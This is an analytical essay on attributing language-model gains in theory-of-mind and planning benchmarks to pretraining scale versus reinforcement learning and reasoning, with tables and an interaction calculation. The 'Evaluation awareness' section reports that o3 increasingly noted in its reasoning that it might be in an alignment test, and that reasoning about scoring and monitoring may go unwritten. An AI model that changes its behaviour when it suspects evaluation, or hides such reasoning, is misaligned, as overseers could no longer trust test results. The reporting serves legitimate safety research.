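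This training took only about 1/130,000 of the compute for pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. Two passes over the questions produce 102,400 responses, and the estimate assumes that each story and response together came to 1,000 tokens, and that each token took 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on. The table shows accuracy on the fourth-order questions. The last column is for supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models directly on the right answers, without any reasoning.

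| Qwen2.5 model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, a 14-fold increase in model size added 5 points to the score. Reinforcement learning added 62 points to the smallest model's score, raising it far above that of OpenAI's GPT-4o (46.2%).

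The models' written reasoning did not improve along with their accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model cut the length of its responses by 88% while its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of the same kind of story, nearly doubled. The smallest models often repeated the answer in place of reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and saw it in models with up to 3 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter models kept writing out who knew what. Even at that size, higher accuracy did not mean better reasoning. GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's reasoning at 0.83 out of 1 and that of the trained long-context model at 0.72, although DeepSeek-V3 got only 58.7% of the questions right. Supervised fine-tuning with no reasoning at all did about as well as reinforcement learning, but it also cut the models' scores on GSM8K math problems almost to zero, which reinforcement learning did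 not.

One explanation is that the stories have a shortcut. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a simple rule that correctly answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the question left. For "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carl thinks the key is?", the rule gives the place where the key was when Anna went out and ignores Ben and Carl. They checked eight theory-of-mind datasets and found shortcuts in four, including every dataset that Lu and colleagues used for testing.

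Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, report results that fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 66% on first-order questions to 34% on fourth-order ones. After they trained it on questions of the first three orders, its accuracy instead rose with difficulty, from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones, which it had never trained on. They also trained the model on seven combinations of three datasets and tested it on a fourth, OpenToM, where it scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when prompted to reason. The benefit also disappeared when the question format changed. Training on one set of conversations raised accuracy on questions with two possible answers from 27% to 91.5%. When the model had to list the characters who knew something in such conversations,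 it scored 41%, compared with 43% for the untrained model.

All three of those training datasets are among the four with shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts, and averaged the results of three runs. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.4% to 89.1% on OpenToM, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score and hardly changed the ExploreToM score. When the researchers altered stories so that the right answer flipped, for example by changing "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

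The reasoning can generalize if the training data doesn't reward a shortcut, but the gains on other datasets are much smaller than the 43 points on OpenToM. Part of that 43-point gain came from compute used in answering. When Zhong and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning but had them answer immediately, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 78.7% instead of 89.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% instead of 83.0%.

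### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More reasoning does not always help with belief questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% on the same benchmark, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretraining, scored 69.4%. R1 did much better than V3 in Jia and colleagues' strategic games, however. On the other two benchmarks, o3's reasoning effort made almost no difference.

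Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but a cap on response length may explain much of their result. Where they could, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's wrong responses on Hi-ToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, so the cap may have cut many of them off before the model reached an answer. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if it had been running out of tokens. If the cap also covered o3's hidden reasoning, it could explain o3's decline too.

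Other studies give a less dramatic picture. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", reviews this work. It describes reasoning models' gains in theory of mind more as greater robustness to the wording of a prompt than as a new ability.

### Evaluation awareness during one training run

For self-knowledge, the clearest evidence at a fixed size comes from the training of o3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tracked how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. On such tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The training tasks did not include alignment tests. OpenAI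 returned to the result in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

The rate stayed at zero on tests of capability, so the model did not simply mention tests more often everywhere. OpenAI also measured a broader category, any reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored, which became more common on both kinds of test. In one of them it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase there.

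Training between the end of this run and the released model lowered the broader measure from 54.9% to 2.7% on one test and raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% on another. These rates cover only what the model writes, and OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether a fall means that the model reasons less about such things or has stopped writing that reasoning down.

Anyone who compared the released o3 with an older, smaller model could easily have attributed the whole difference in stated awareness to scale. OpenAI has not published o3's size or the compute used in this run, so it is unknown how the rise compares with the effect of size.

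### Planning puzzles since 2024

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 of these puzzles, each with three to five blocks, from their benchmark PlanBench. They also used a disguised version that renames the actions and relations but keeps the logic. The table shows the share solved without a worked example.

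| Model | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The larger Llama model, with nearly six times as many parameters as the smaller one, scored 28 points higher on the plain puzzles but almost no higher on the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues guess that OpenAI built o1 on a modified GPT-4o. If they are right, post-training and longer reasoning produced most of the difference between the first row and the last. The reasoning cost $42.12 per 100 puzzles, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Performance also dropped on larger puzzles, with o1-preview solving only 24% of a set that needed at least 20 moves.

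Those scores are now out of date. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the disguised puzzles, without extra tools, in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. Across four PlanBench datasets, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while the earlier and presumably smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Pretraining compute is unlikely to explain why GPT-5-mini did better. The gap could come from how much each model reasoned by default. It could also come from the grading, because a language model compared each plan with a single reference plan and may have rejected valid alternatives.

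In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) avoided the grading problem by checking every plan with a validation program. They wrote 360 new, much harder puzzles of eight kinds, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks.

| System | Plain puzzles solved | Disguised puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
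| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models may also differ in pretraining. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 would have been cleaner, but they did not test V3.

The software around a model can matter as much as its training. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate the disguised puzzles into a formal planning language for a conventional planning program to solve. This raised the share solved from 33.3% to 100% with no change in training compute. Anyone who compared the higher score with other models' scores without tools would wrongly attribute the 67-point gain from the software to GPT-5.4 itself.

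### Why the shares depend on the order of accounting

Defenders of pretraining can reply that these methods work better on models with more pretraining, so some of the gain from later training should be attributed to pretraining. The algorithm that Lu and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives a reason to expect this. If all 16 responses to a question are equally wrong, none has an above-average reward, and the model learns nothing about the right answer from that question. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one right response is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 99% for p = 24%, 15% for p = 1%, and 0.2% for p = 0.01%. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) argues more generally that GRPO only reweights what the base model could already produce, and that it helps with new kinds of task only when they suit the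 model's pretrained tendencies.

On this account, pretraining has to bring a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. The smallest Qwen2.5 model already answered 24% of belief questions correctly, so more pretraining could add little. A model that never solves a disguised puzzle would still need more pretraining.

Larger models may also learn something more useful from the same training. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning that trained models had written about the fourth-order questions, with the final sentence removed. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3% with reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter long-context model, but only to 55.8% with reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter one. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write if-then rules linking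 what a character perceives to what the character does. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters improved GPT-4o-mini's performance.

If the two factors do interact, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a small model scores 10%. A larger one scores 20%, the small one scores 25% after further training, and the larger one scores 70% after the same training. The total gain is 60 points. Counting pretraining first gives it 10 points and further training 50. Counting further training first gives it 15 points and pretraining 45. The share that belongs to pretraining is therefore 17% or 75%, from the same four scores. The disputed amount is the interaction:

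I = S(both) − S(size only) − S(further step only) + S(neither)

which here is 70 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 35 points. The Shapley method that Mertens and colleagues used would average the two orders and give pretraining 46%, but splitting the 35 points evenly is a convention.

The next table shows the same calculation for published theory-of-mind scores. The further step is reinforcement learning in the two Qwen2.5 rows and switching on reasoning in the two Qwen3 rows.

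| Test and models | Neither | Larger size only | Further step only | Both | Interaction | Share for size, counted first or last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 40.6 | 46.4 | 83.0 | 89.1 | 0.3 | 12% or 13% |
| Fourth-order questions, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B | 23.8 | 28.8 | 85.8 | 82.8 | −8.0 | 8% or −5% |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen3 8B and 32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 17.1 | 23% or 163% |
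| ToMBench, Qwen3 8B and 32B | 67.4 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 77.5 | −3.4 | 79% or 46% |

The reply holds in only one of the four rows. On Hi-ToM, reasoning helped the larger Qwen3 model and hurt the smaller one, though the cap on response length may be responsible. A result like this is how a share can exceed 100%. On ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, reasoning helped the smaller model more. In the fourth-order row, the smaller model gained more from training, perhaps because a shortcut needs little capacity.

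OpenToM is the only benchmark where the order makes no real difference, and that depends on measuring in percentage points. In log-odds, the larger size adds 0.24 before reinforcement learning and 0.52 after it, so the same four scores show a clear interaction between size and reinforcement learning.

A developer choosing its next step does not need shares, only the gain each option would add to its current model. In the invented example, more pretraining adds 10 points if the developer will do no further training and 45 points if it will.
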